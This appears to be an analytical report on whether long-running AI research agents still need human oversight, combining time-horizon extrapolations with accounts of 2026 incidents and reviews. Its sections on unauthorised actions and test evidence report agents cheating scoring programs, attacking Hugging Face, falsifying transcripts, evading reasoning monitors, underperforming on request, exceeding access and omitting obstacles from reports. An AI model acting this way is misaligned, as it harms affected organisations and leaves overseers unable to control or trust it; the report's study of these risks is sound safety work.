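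Kirgis and colleagues identified five recurring problems. The agents misjudged what would be good enough to publish, responded unimaginatively when their research design had flaws, and didn't back out of dead ends effectively. They also managed their resources poorly and drifted from their instructions. Better programming would do little to fix most of these problems.

According to R&D World, the agents never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds of reviewing their own drafts, and their reviews raised many of the problems that the human experts later found. But the agents mostly failed to act on these problems and continued in unpromising directions. In their final reports, they cited the most lenient of their review tools, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

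Two projects are a very small sample. Agents that could succeed at 70 percent of such projects would still fail both about one time in eleven. The judges had also written their own papers on the same questions, so they were well informed but may have been hard to satisfy. A second model had the same problems, though both models were older than GPT-6 Astra.

Newer tests also show that AI models have weak judgement. METR, which designs AI evaluations, asked models to design some and found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Owen (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, reports that early results from InnovationEval, a separate test built by Epoch AI, indicate that AI cannot yet automate AI research.

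### Time horizons above 16 hours

Progress looks much faster on tasks that a computer can score. In January METR (2026) calculated that time horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with 109 days on its older set of tasks. Other recent estimates are closer to the four months mentioned earlier.

These trends became harder to follow in 2026 because METR had too few long tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that most tasks in the original set took people eight hours or less. When a model completes most of the longest tasks in a test, the test can't show how much more the model could do, and in May METR called estimates above 16 hours unreliable.

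METR has since added much longer tasks. Its newest results, published on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), cover publicly available models. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months. So the exponential trend seems to have continued past 16 hours.

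How METR scores cheating also affects the result. An agent can sometimes pass a test by exploiting the scoring program. METR then has to decide whether to count the attempt as a success, as a failure or not at all. The estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended on this choice, and METR described its June figures as not robust.

Success on METR's tasks may not carry over to a laboratory. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that agents do substantially worse when their work is scored as a whole rather than by an algorithm. Naam estimates that agents reach 80 percent success only on tasks of about nine minutes in Google's real work and 16 minutes in OpenAI's, compared with four hours for Claude Mythos Preview on METR's tasks. Part of the gap arises because METR measures task length by how long skilled non-specialists take. A specialist might be up to ten times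 faster, but the gap is more than tenfold at both companies.

### From 16 hours to a month

Toby Ord suggested a simple way to extrapolate in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). He assumed that an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of the task, measured in the time a person would need. If h is the model's 50 percent time horizon, its chance of completing a task of length t is

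P(success) = 0.5^(t/h)

An agent with a 16-hour horizon would complete 18 percent of 40-hour tasks but only 0.1 percent of 160-hour tasks. To complete 90 percent of 160-hour tasks, it would need a horizon of about 1,050 hours, six doublings away. Starting from the spring of 2026, those doublings would take until the autumn of 2027 if the horizon doubled every 89 days, the spring of 2028 if it doubled every four months, or the autumn of 2029 at the older rate of every seven months.

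The formula also shows how much cheating could change a model's time horizon. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model honestly completes half of a set of 16-hour tasks and passes another fifth by cheating. Its horizon is 16 hours if METR counts the cheating as failure, about 24 hours if METR leaves those attempts out, and about 31 hours if METR counts them as successes. The highest estimate is nearly double the lowest, but that gap equals only a few months of growth. Errors in the human completion times have a similar effect. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a consistent error in those times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while the doubling times moved by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis.

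The assumption of a constant failure rate matters more, and the evidence doesn't fit it well. If the failure rate were constant, a model's 80 percent horizon would be about a third of its 50 percent horizon. GPT-5's 50 percent horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes would then imply an 80 percent horizon of 44 minutes, but *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports that METR measured 25 minutes. Claude Mythos Preview's 50 percent horizon of at least 16 hours would imply an 80 percent horizon of more than five hours, but Naam reports four hours.

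OpenAI's figures differ from the formula in the same way. If the average task takes three hours in the two-to-four-hour group and six hours in the longer group, the 46 percent success rate on the shorter tasks implies 21 percent on the longer ones, but OpenAI reported 35 percent. The agents fail more short tasks and complete more long ones than a constant failure rate predicts, probably because tasks of the same length vary greatly in difficulty.

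Adding one number to the formula allows for this:

P(success) = 0.5^((t/h)^k)

A k of 1 means the failure rate is constant, and a lower k means success falls more slowly as tasks get longer. A k of 0.67 fits both of GPT-5's horizons.

| Starting from a 16-hour horizon | Constant failure rate (k = 1) | Curve that fits GPT-5 (k = 0.67) |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 40-hour tasks | 18 percent | 28 percent |
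| Success on 160-hour tasks | 0.1 percent | 4 percent |
| Horizon needed for 90 percent success at 160 hours | 1,050 hours | 2,700 hours |
| Time needed at 89 days per doubling | 18 months | 22 months |
| Time needed at four months per doubling | 24 months | 30 months |
| Time needed at seven months per doubling | 42 months | 52 months |

The flatter curve means agents will complete some month-long projects sooner than Ord's formula predicts, but will become reliable at them later than it predicts. A company might therefore see impressive successes well before it could leave such projects to agents.

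METR's latest figures start the calculation from a longer time horizon. If GPT-6 Astra had a 40-hour horizon at its September 2026 release, and horizons double every 3.6 months, agents would reach 90 percent success on month-long tasks around February 2028 with a constant failure rate, or July 2028 with the flatter curve. OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher, March 2028, falls between the two.

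Figures from real work give a later date. A curve through OpenAI's two October success rates has a k of 0.44 and a 50 percent horizon of about 2.3 hours. It predicts success rates of about 9 percent on a 40-hour task and 1 percent on a 160-hour task. Reaching 90 percent at 160 hours would then take about 12 doublings of the horizon, which is about three years if each doubling takes 89 days and just over four years if each takes four months. Two averages are weak evidence for a curve extended this far, but the curve also implies an 80 percent horizon of about ten minutes, not far from Naam's estimate of 16.

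### Agents that check and restart their own work

The calculations so far assume that a failure ends the project. An agent that can detect failure could do much better by dividing the project into pieces and repeating each one until it passes a check. Let s be the chance that an attempt at one piece succeeds, and f the share of failed attempts that the check wrongly accepts. If the agent retries until the check accepts an attempt, the chance that the accepted piece is sound is

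s / (s + (1 − s) × f)

A 160-hour project might consist of ten pieces of 16 hours each, and an agent with a 16-hour horizon would complete each piece half the time. The success of the whole project then depends on how well the pieces are checked.

| Failed attempts that the check accepts | Chance that all ten pieces are sound |
|---|---|
| None | 100 percent |
| 5 percent | 61 percent |
| 20 percent | 16 percent |
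| All | 0.1 percent |

With a perfect check, an agent needs only about two attempts per piece to complete a project that it would otherwise almost never finish. If the check misses one failure in five, the agent will still finish, but the result will contain an undetected fault five times out of six.

Ryan Greenblatt argued in 2026 that something like this already happens in programming. He estimated that in March, public models had a 50 percent horizon of between a month and several years on large software tasks that are easy and cheap to check and need few new ideas. Agents can write a set of tests and keep improving the program until it passes, so one mistake seldom ruins the project. He thought the horizon at 90 percent reliability was much shorter, more like hours or days.

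In a discussion of Greenblatt's estimate, another participant objected that a large team of people could do much of this work even if each person knew little about the project and stayed only a few days. For example, if the task is to write a program that copies an existing one, anyone can pick a failing test and fix it. Greenblatt largely agreed. An agent's success at a year of such work may therefore show only that it can do a few days of work many times over. Greenblatt also thought that little AI research is so easy to check, so success at programming is weak evidence of success at research. Training a large model to see whether an idea works can be very expensive, and interpreting the result often takes judgement.

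Dividing research into pieces may also be difficult. In Second Thoughts' *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks*, a software engineer who helped create what became Google Docs argues that work on one part of a large project teaches people things they need for the others. Many small observations can eventually lead them to rethink the whole approach. An agent that forgets what it learned after each piece would miss this. Agents can keep notes, but that doesn't guarantee they learn from them. Epoch AI tested whether models improve by playing a complex board game repeatedly and found little evidence that they do (*The Epoch Brief*, 2026).

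Retrying also helps only if a new attempt has a fresh chance of success. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested often detected serious problems but continued in the same direction. In the formula, s would then fall close to zero after the first failure. A better check alone would not have saved those projects, because the agents also needed a better idea of what to try next.

### How long people will be needed for success

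There is strong evidence today that open-ended research projects lasting a month still need people. The success rates inside OpenAI are far too low for such projects, the rejected papers had problems that more attempts would probably not have fixed, and METR's tests of judgement support the same conclusion. The evidence is much weaker for long projects whose results can be checked easily and reliably. Some of these may already need people only to choose the goal and write the test.

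At the end of 2028, open-ended research projects will more likely than not still need people to succeed, but the evidence doesn't justify near-certainty. If METR's trend continues, AI would reliably complete month-long scorable tasks before then, while the success rates from OpenAI's real work suggest 2029 or later. Nobody has a comparable trend for research judgement. A new training method that improved judgement could end the need for people sooner than these projections suggest.

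People could stop being needed for success even while agents working alone still fail often. Under the wording proposed earlier, people are needed for success if agents alone complete at least 25 percent fewer projects than agents with human oversight. If agents completed 60 percent of projects alone and 75 percent with oversight, the shortfall would be only 20 percent, so people would not count as needed. Agents alone would still fail at two projects in five, and some of those failures might do serious damage.

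Reliability good enough for research may be far too low for safety. A company can tolerate losing one month-long project in ten if agents are cheap, but it may not be able to tolerate a serious accident in even one in a hundred. If agents fail at a constant rate, raising their success on month-long tasks from 90 to 99 percent would take a 50 percent horizon of about 11,000 hours, or more than three further doublings. METR doesn't publish 99 percent horizons because measuring them accurately would require many more tasks.

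A successful project can be dangerous, while most failed ones are harmless. An agent might finish a month of work on time because it switched off a monitoring program that was slowing it down, and it may not mention this in its reports. Mowshowitz writes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI found its November models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. Unless someone discovered what the agent had done, the company would record the project as a success.

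## Whether AI systems can be trusted to work unsupervised

An agent that completes a month of research can still do damage along the way. The argument that it would be unsafe to leave such an agent alone has three premises:

1. AI systems sometimes do things that nobody authorised.
2. The causes of this behaviour will persist as tasks get longer.
3. Longer tasks give agents more opportunity to do harm.

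If all three are true, letting AI systems do long tasks unsupervised carries a serious risk. Whether people could reduce that risk by checking the work is a separate question.

### Unauthorised actions in 2026

The best-documented case is the July attack on Hugging Face by about 700 OpenAI agents, which grew out of hacking tests with tens of thousands of agents. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports findings from six days at OpenAI. The attack's main purpose seems to have been to learn how the tests' scoring program worked, so that agents could trick it. The agents that looked for ways to cheat had usually received an impossible task by mistake. Many agents realised that the attack was unethical and out of scope, but joined because they expected it to help the group.

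At most 3 or 4 percent of all the agents tested joined the attack. But 533 agents were in contact through a shared message board when the attack began to spread, and over 90 percent of those quickly joined. Wijk and colleagues also found that agents had falsified parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated. The changes were small, and the agents' reasoning suggested they were trying to fool the scoring program rather than people, but human reviewers rely on the same transcripts.

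The AI Security Institute's 122 test runs followed later that month. Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of the runs, or about 8 percent. The rate varied widely between models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took such actions in 9 of its 43 runs (21 percent), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3 percent), and the five other models in none of their combined 44. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

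In September the AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* puts the rate at 29.2 percent of runs for Astra and 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI then shelved the October release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

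By mid-October, OpenAI had listed 19 incidents on a public page. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, notes that most happened in May or June and that OpenAI discovered or disclosed them months later. In one case, a model downloaded 24 years of hospital data from a government website that had at first refused it access. In another, a model made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it. Both models had questioned in their written reasoning whether they should go ahead.

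The true number of incidents is probably much higher. On 16 November California's attorney general sued OpenAI over at least 80 of them, according to Inc. Russia. OpenAI denies that it systematically neglected safety and objects that the suit singles out one company for an industry-wide problem. Centrum.cz's *AI se znovu vymkla kontrole a pronikla do cizích systémů* reports the state's claim that OpenAI acknowledged the 80 cases in an internal investigation, which no court has yet tested. Companies also lack a common rule for what to count. OpenAI, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, said that the industry has no clear standard for reporting misalignment in training, evaluation and deployment.

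Anthropic has disclosed four incidents, all in hacking tests built by the same outside partner. An earlier search of 141,006 runs missed the fourth, which surfaced in August. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, according to noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a filter had flagged for signs of internet access. Anthropic says the review found no other case of similar or worse severity.

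AI systems clearly do sometimes act without authorisation, but it is much less certain how often they would do so in ordinary research.

### How far the rates apply to ordinary work

Many of these cases arose under unusual conditions. The AI Security Institute used permissive settings, and OpenAI notes that the institute's instructions specified which simulated networks the agents could attack, but not how they could use the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't succeed within the rules. Anthropic's models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. The Hugging Face attack took place under reduced safeguards, and OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) concludes that the company's production safeguards would have detected it as unsafe.

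Customers who use released models for everyday work should therefore expect far lower rates. This does not apply to research inside AI companies, where models sometimes run without the usual filters, as Transformer, a publication about AI, points out. Naam noted that OpenAI's researchers sometimes assign impossible tasks in real work, so models don't encounter them only in badly designed tests.

AI systems have also taken unauthorised actions in work unrelated to hacking. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that was looking for faster ways to train a small language model. It was told to post its results only on the company's internal chat, but it published them on a public website that its environment should have kept out of reach. Earlier models had given up at that point. OpenAI saw enough behaviour of this kind during limited internal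 use that it paused access to the model. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* reports that an agent called ROME mined cryptocurrency without permission during training. The Press Trust of India reported that in September an agent in an OpenAI training run contacted an outside chatbot despite controls on internet access.

The objection about missing safeguards also partly supports the case for oversight. If agents behave well only when software is monitoring them, they can't be trusted to work unsupervised. A company could still stop human review and keep its automated filters, so this doesn't show that people must do the monitoring. However, OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers, warns that monitoring can miss problems and recommends human approval for consequential actions.

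The AI Security Institute defines cheating as taking a prohibited or out-of-scope action to achieve a task's goal. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model the institute tested tried to cheat at least sometimes, and that the models often did not admit it afterwards. METR found cheating in at least 16 percent of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more, according to the summary in URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*.

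| Rate | Conditions | Use as a guide to long AI research tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 8 percent of runs had unsanctioned actions (AI Security Institute) | Hacking task, live internet, filters off, some faulty instructions | Probably too high for most projects, but relevant to agents that are stuck |
| 29.2 percent for Astra, 6.3 percent for Sol (The Next Web) | Simulated attack, filters off | Useful for comparing models, not as a rate |
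| 12.6 percent for Sol, 7.8 percent for Mythos Preview (Axios) | Attempts to cheat in hacking tests | Fair for work with an automatic score |
| At least 16 percent of successful long runs (URIBurner) | Cheating on hard tasks of eight hours or more | Closest in length, but many cheats would do little damage |
| 4 incidents in 481 million transcripts (noze) | Search for severe cases that involved the internet | Too low, since it would miss harm inside the company's own systems |

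The highest and lowest of these rates differ by a factor of more than ten million, mostly because they count different things. None of them measures the chance that an agent will do something seriously harmful during a month of ordinary research. The cheating rates are probably the most relevant because AI research relies heavily on automatic scores. They suggest small violations would be common in month-long projects but provide little information about large ones.

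### Whether the causes will persist

One cause is reinforcement learning, a training method in which a program scores an agent's output and the agent becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner quoted by Forlini, thinks that OpenAI's agents had probably been rewarded for cheating that the scoring program did not notice. The hospital case shows how this can happen, since OpenAI's automated grader marked some of the model's responses as correct. Longer tasks make cheating harder to catch because a grader has more to check. On 6 October, one of OpenAI's automated graders itself tried to upload fraudulent reports.

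Persistence is another cause, but companies can't simply remove it, because an agent that gives up at the first obstacle will not finish a month-long project. They need an agent that keeps trying permitted approaches and stops when none are left. OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs. That problem was easier to fix, because training the model to remember instructions kept it aligned for longer.

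Alignment methods have also improved in other ways. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of over 54,000 internal coding tasks. The website Failure First cites a test from the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the report that accompanied the model, in which the rate of destructive actions fell from 8.2 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 to 0.8 percent for Mythos Preview. Anthropic's system cards rate the risk from misalignment as low, and METR's reviewers agreed that the company's July models posed little catastrophic risk.

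A model can pose a low risk of catastrophe and still commit smaller violations often. The ratings also describe models as Anthropic uses them, under monitoring, so they don't show that the risk would stay low without it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that a new 24-hour review before wider internal use did not reveal the most concerning behaviour, which emerged only later, when Anthropic's staff were using the model under monitoring.

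How much Astra improved also depends on the test. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that in one of OpenAI's tests, Sol went beyond the authorised target 48 percent of the time and Astra never did. In the AI Security Institute's simulation, Astra was more than four times as likely as Sol to carry out an unsanctioned attack. Astra's greater skill could explain part of this difference, because the institute's rates count completed attacks and Sol may have tried and failed. Unclear limits could explain another part, but Futurum's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra still left its scope in a minority of cases when the instructions made it explicit. Six days after the release, OpenAI updated *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to say that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

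Training a model to fix one problem can also create another. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* describes an incident OpenAI disclosed on 18 November, in which an agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient but never ran them. OpenAI suspects that the behaviour came from training meant to make models resist malicious instructions hidden in text.

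Developers seem able to sharply reduce a particular failure once they have noticed it and built a test for it, but new failures keep appearing. Noticing can take time, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or did not act on several early signs. The causes of these failures will therefore probably persist for at least the next few generations of models. The evidence that they will persist beyond that is weaker, and they may not if automated repair of alignment failures works.

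### Why good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence

Tests are most informative when a model behaves in them as it would in real work. Models now often recognise tests, as GPT-6.2 Astra did in 85 percent of the AI Security Institute's runs. According to Failure First, Claude Mythos Preview showed signs of having recognised a test without saying so in about 29 percent of cases.

Suppose an auditor thinks a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, where an unsafe model does something unauthorised in 10 percent of tasks except when it recognises a test. The model then passes 50 tests in a row. If it can't recognise tests, an unsafe model would pass all 50 only about once in 200 attempts, so the auditor should be 99 percent confident that the model is safe. If it recognises 29 percent of tests, she should be 98 percent confident. But if it recognises 85 percent, an unsafe model would pass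 all 50 nearly half the time, and her confidence should rise only to 68 percent.

This example assumes the worst about the unsafe model. A model's recognising that it is being tested can also make its bad behaviour less alarming, because an agent that thinks its target is fictional may do things it would not do to a real company. The AI Security Institute can't yet say how far its agents believed their scenario was fictional, and describes the evidence as mixed. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face knew they were in an evaluation and attacked a real company anyway.

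When a model's behaviour is ambiguous, investigators read its written reasoning, the notes it produces before and between actions. That is how they know that agents had doubts about taking the hospital data and using the wallet. OpenAI reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's. Astra has more control over what it writes and is less likely to include incriminating information. It could underperform undetected when testers asked it to, and it sometimes evaded the company's monitors when asked to carry out sabotage. Futurum adds that Astra's notes are shorter and more compressed, which gives monitors less to examine.

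OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It has found no sign of reasoning hidden in unrelated text, so it thinks the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. This is somewhat reassuring about research, which needs a lot of reasoning, but OpenAI does not claim to know how long this will remain true.

Harder monitoring also affects how to interpret the improvement from Sol to Astra. The number of flags depends on how often a model misbehaves and on how often the monitor notices:

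flags = misaligned actions × share that the monitor catches

If the monitor caught the same share of both models' misaligned actions, half as many flags would mean that Astra misbehaved half as much as Sol. But if it caught 80 percent of Sol's misaligned actions and 60 percent of Astra's, Astra misbehaved only a third less. If it caught just 40 percent of Astra's, there was no improvement. These percentages are hypothetical, and OpenAI's other tests suggest that at least some of the improvement is probably real. Evaluators could settle the question by testing the monitor with planted violations, much as human reviewers are tested with planted errors.

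### What longer tasks add to the risk

Let u be the chance of a serious unauthorised action in an hour's worth of skilled human work. If u stays constant throughout a task of T hours,

P(at least one serious unauthorised action) = 1 − (1 − u)^T

If u were one in 10,000, the chance would be 0.04 percent for a four-hour task and 1.6 percent for a month-long one. Developers would have to reduce u by a factor of 40 to make the month-long task as safe as the four-hour one. If each new model halved u, which is roughly the improvement OpenAI reports from Sol to Astra, that would take more than five generations.

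But this comparison exaggerates the effect of length, because a month-long task also gets more done. A company that needs 1,600 hours of work could assign 400 four-hour tasks or ten month-long ones, and it should expect 0.16 serious incidents either way. Longer tasks might even be safer per hour. If agents misbehave mainly because some tasks are impossible, and long tasks are impossible no more often than short ones, ten long tasks would lead to fewer incidents than 400 short ones.

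Long tasks are more dangerous mainly because harm can go unnoticed for longer. If a person reviews the work only at the end of each task, an unauthorised action in a four-hour task is followed by an average of two hours' work before anyone checks. In a month-long task, the average is 80 hours. Agents may do those 80 hours of work in much less time, which leaves people less chance to intervene before the damage spreads.

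The hourly rate could also rise during a long task, because an agent may forget its instructions, gain access to more systems or come into contact with other agents. According to noze, each of Anthropic's four incidents happened in a session of 10 to 34 hours, but this is only suggestive without figures for harmless sessions of the same length. OpenAI adds that individually acceptable steps can combine into a result that nobody would have approved, so a reviewer has to consider the whole sequence. Longer sequences are harder to review this way.

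Reuters' *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026) reports that banks now limit these risks by restricting how long their agents can work and which systems they can reach, though no bank has yet had such an incident. A time limit forces a review but rules out month-long tasks. Restricting access is more promising for AI research, since it reduces the damage an agent can do in any hour without shortening its work.

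Longer tasks give agents more opportunity to do harm per task, but not necessarily per hour of work. Long tasks need oversight mainly because they remove the points at which people would naturally have looked at the results. A company could restore some of these points by reviewing the work at intervals, which would still count as human oversight.

### Findings that would change the assessment

A serious unauthorised action during ordinary research, with every standard safeguard running, would raise the need for oversight more than another incident in a hacking test. So would evidence that the hourly rate of such incidents rises with task length, or that agents falsify records to deceive people and not just scoring programs. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 incidents in which agents knowingly acted against their users' intentions, 25 of which involved both overreach and deception.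 The catalogue shows that such behaviour happens, but not how common it is. If their written reasoning becomes even less informative, people will also need other ways to check what agents are doing.

The need for human oversight would fall if several generations of models in a row did better on tests that their developers had not seen. Low violation rates in real work would be even stronger evidence, provided that outsiders had measured how many violations the monitoring catches. Knowing exactly what caused the incidents would also help. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to ask whether misbehaviour can be traced to particular training runs and whether the planned fixes address the root causes. If developers removed such a cause and the misbehaviour disappeared even in unfamiliar situations, that would be good evidence against the claim that the causes will persist.

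The AI Security Institute published an inquiry into Mythos 5's behaviour in October, and in November OpenAI announced that it would let Apollo Research, METR and two other organisations study its unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems. But according to Inc. Russia, Apollo can examine only models and training periods agreed in advance, and OpenAI can withhold material for security or intellectual property reasons. Under those terms, finding sabotage would increase the need for oversight more than finding none would reduce it.

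## Whether people can still check what AI systems produce

Reviewing an agent's work reduces risk only if reviewers have time to look at it and can understand it. Both conditions are becoming harder to meet in AI research. Agents produce far more work per researcher than they did a year ago. Researchers learned to judge this work by doing it, and they now do less of it themselves.

### The oversight gap

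Chan and colleagues call the difference between the oversight that AI research needs and the oversight it gets the "oversight gap":

oversight gap = oversight demand − oversight achieved

Oversight capacity, the amount of oversight people can provide, limits how much oversight a company can achieve, but a company with plenty of capacity may still skip reviews to save time or money. Automating AI research can increase or decrease each of the three quantities.

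| | Effects that narrow the gap | Effects that widen it |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | Agents make fewer errors than people | Agents produce more work to check, make new kinds of error, or speed up progress so that each decision matters more |
| Capacity | Agents leave detailed logs, automation frees researchers' time, and monitoring tools improve | Companies employ fewer researchers, those who remain lose hands-on knowledge, and results become harder to follow |
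| Achieved | Companies monitor agents continuously, which few human employees would accept | Researchers start agents and don't supervise them, or rush their reviews |

The same development can often affect both how much oversight people can provide and how much is needed. Agents that write routine code give researchers more time for checking, but Chan and colleagues note that researchers could instead spend that time making models more capable, which would increase the demand for oversight.

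Oversight can also improve while the gap widens. Suppose a team's work needs ten hours of review a day and gets eight. Agents then quadruple the team's output, so it needs 40 hours of review, and better tools let the same people do the equivalent of 20. The company could truthfully say that its oversight has improved, since people now check two and a half times as much as before, but the gap has grown from two hours a day to 20.

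### The arithmetic of review

OpenAI's researchers each ran an average of 5.7 agent workdays a day in October, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026). An agent workday is eight hours of running time. Infobae gives the same figure and reports an elevenfold increase since May. In its September report, OpenAI counted 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday in mid-August, and before June the agents' total running time was still less than total human working time.

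If reviewing a piece of work takes a tenth of the time the work took, the hours of review per day are

review hours = 8 × agent workdays × 0.10

Rounding 5.7 up to six gives 4.8 hours of review, more than half of a researcher's day. Infobae describes the 5.7 figure as an average per calendar day, so people who review only on weekdays would have about eight agent workdays to check each weekday. The last column below assumes a researcher can spend four hours a day on review.

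| Agent workdays per researcher per day | Hours needed to review everything | Share reviewed in four hours |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 2.5 | all |
| 6 | 4.8 | 83 percent |
| 8 | 6.4 | 63 percent |
| 20 | 16 | 25 percent |

At 20 agent workdays, a researcher who spent eight hours only on review would get through half of the work. Somewhere between six and 20 agent workdays, people have to start checking samples instead of reviewing everything. If running time kept growing as fast as it did from May to October, the average would reach 20 early in 2027, though the cost of computing may well slow that growth. The heaviest users have probably reached 20 already. More than a tenth of OpenAI's researchers had at least 16 agents running at once by mid-October, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*.

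Running time is a crude measure of how much there is to review. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that the total running time includes subagents, which are agents that other agents start, and that it does not measure equivalent human work. An agent that watches a training run for eight hours may produce only one line worth reading, while another may write as much in an hour as a person would in a day.

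The 10 percent is also an assumption, and it may be much too low for difficult work. AI as Normal Technology reports that after the test in which agents tried to answer the research questions of two unpublished papers, the team spent over 100 hours analysing the agents' logs. That is more than 50 hours for each run of up to six days, or roughly a third of the running time. At that rate, six agent workdays would need 16 hours of review. The team was studying why the agents failed, which takes longer than deciding whether to accept their work. The papers' authors could reject the results after reading only the finished drafts, but they had already spent months on the same questions. A finished draft also wouldn't show whether an agent had done something unauthorised, so reviewers who care about safety need to read at least some of the logs.

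Undetected errors can affect later work. On 6 October, OpenAI released a collection of mathematical results from an internal model. The Rundown AI reports that the next day OpenAI revised 14 manuscripts and withdrew three others after someone found a sign error that undermined one argument and the work that depended on it. Mathematicians can check a proof line by line, but a flaw in a training method may show up only in the behaviour of a model already trained with it.

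OpenAI reported in November that the documented time people spent working on safety and alignment rose by 77 percent between January and September. Much of that time goes to research rather than review, and even if all of it went to review, it would have grown far more slowly than the agents' running time.

### Review comments in open-source projects

AI companies publish little about how their staff review code, but open-source projects review code in public. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, studied projects from 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. They looked at pull requests, which are proposed code changes that other people can review before a project adopts them. They compared the first quarter of 2024, when their methods detected no AI-written pull requests, with the three quarters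 from October 2025 to June 2026. Each quarter had between 54,000 and 162,000 adopted pull requests.

The share of pull requests that another person reviewed hardly changed, except among 42 accounts that used automation to submit very large numbers of changes. It stayed at about 80 percent where the researchers detected no use of AI. The rate was about eight percentage points lower for pull requests with signs of AI use, but this difference disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor. For the 42 automated accounts, the rate fell from about 50 percent to below 30 percent, or to about 40 percent in projects that were active throughout.

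Reviewers also commented much less. By June 2026, human reviewers wrote 36 percent as many comments per thousand lines of AI-assisted code as reviewers had written per thousand lines in early 2024. For code without detected AI use, the figure was 46 percent. A manager who tracked only whether someone had reviewed each change would have missed this decline.

Over the same period, regular contributors submitted a median of 183 percent more code, or 2.8 times the earlier amount. Multiplying 2.8 by 0.46 gives 1.3, so reviewers may have written about as many comments per contributor as before, or slightly more, but spread them over nearly three times as much code. This estimate is rough because it combines a median with an average over all projects, but it is consistent with reviewers' time staying nearly fixed while the volume of code grows.

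Reviewers may leave fewer comments per line without missing more errors. AI systems may use more lines to do the same job, or automated tools may fix small faults before a person sees the code. Bodkin and colleagues treat comments as a stand-in for attention and did not measure how many errors got through. By the end, they could trace AI use in only 17 percent of pull requests. That figure is a minimum, so the group without detected AI use must contain some AI-written code. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic may also review their code quite differently from open-source volunteers.

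Some of their staff describe a larger change than the one seen in the open-source figures. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." Another OpenAI researcher, who posts as roon, wrote that people were still reading the code one or one and a half generations of models ago, but now have to ask a second copy of Astra to read what the first one wrote. Two researchers can't speak for a whole company, but neither had an obvious reason to make human review look weaker than it is.

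### Loss of understanding and skill

A company can fix a shortage of review time by hiring people or slowing its agents, but a shortage of people who understand the work is harder to fix. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. As automation improves, operators do less of the work by hand, so they lose skill and know less about the system's current state. But they still have to step in when the automation fails, and those are often the hardest cases.

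Shen and Tamkin's *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), which Bodkin and colleagues cite, is the most direct experiment on programmers. Shen and Tamkin asked 52 mostly junior developers to complete short tasks with a programming library that was new to them, and randomly chose which of them could use an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the developers with AI help averaged 50 percent and the others 67 percent. The developers with AI help did worse at code reading, debugging and understanding concepts, and on average they did not finish significantly faster. Those who asked the assistant to explain things did better than those who let it write the code.

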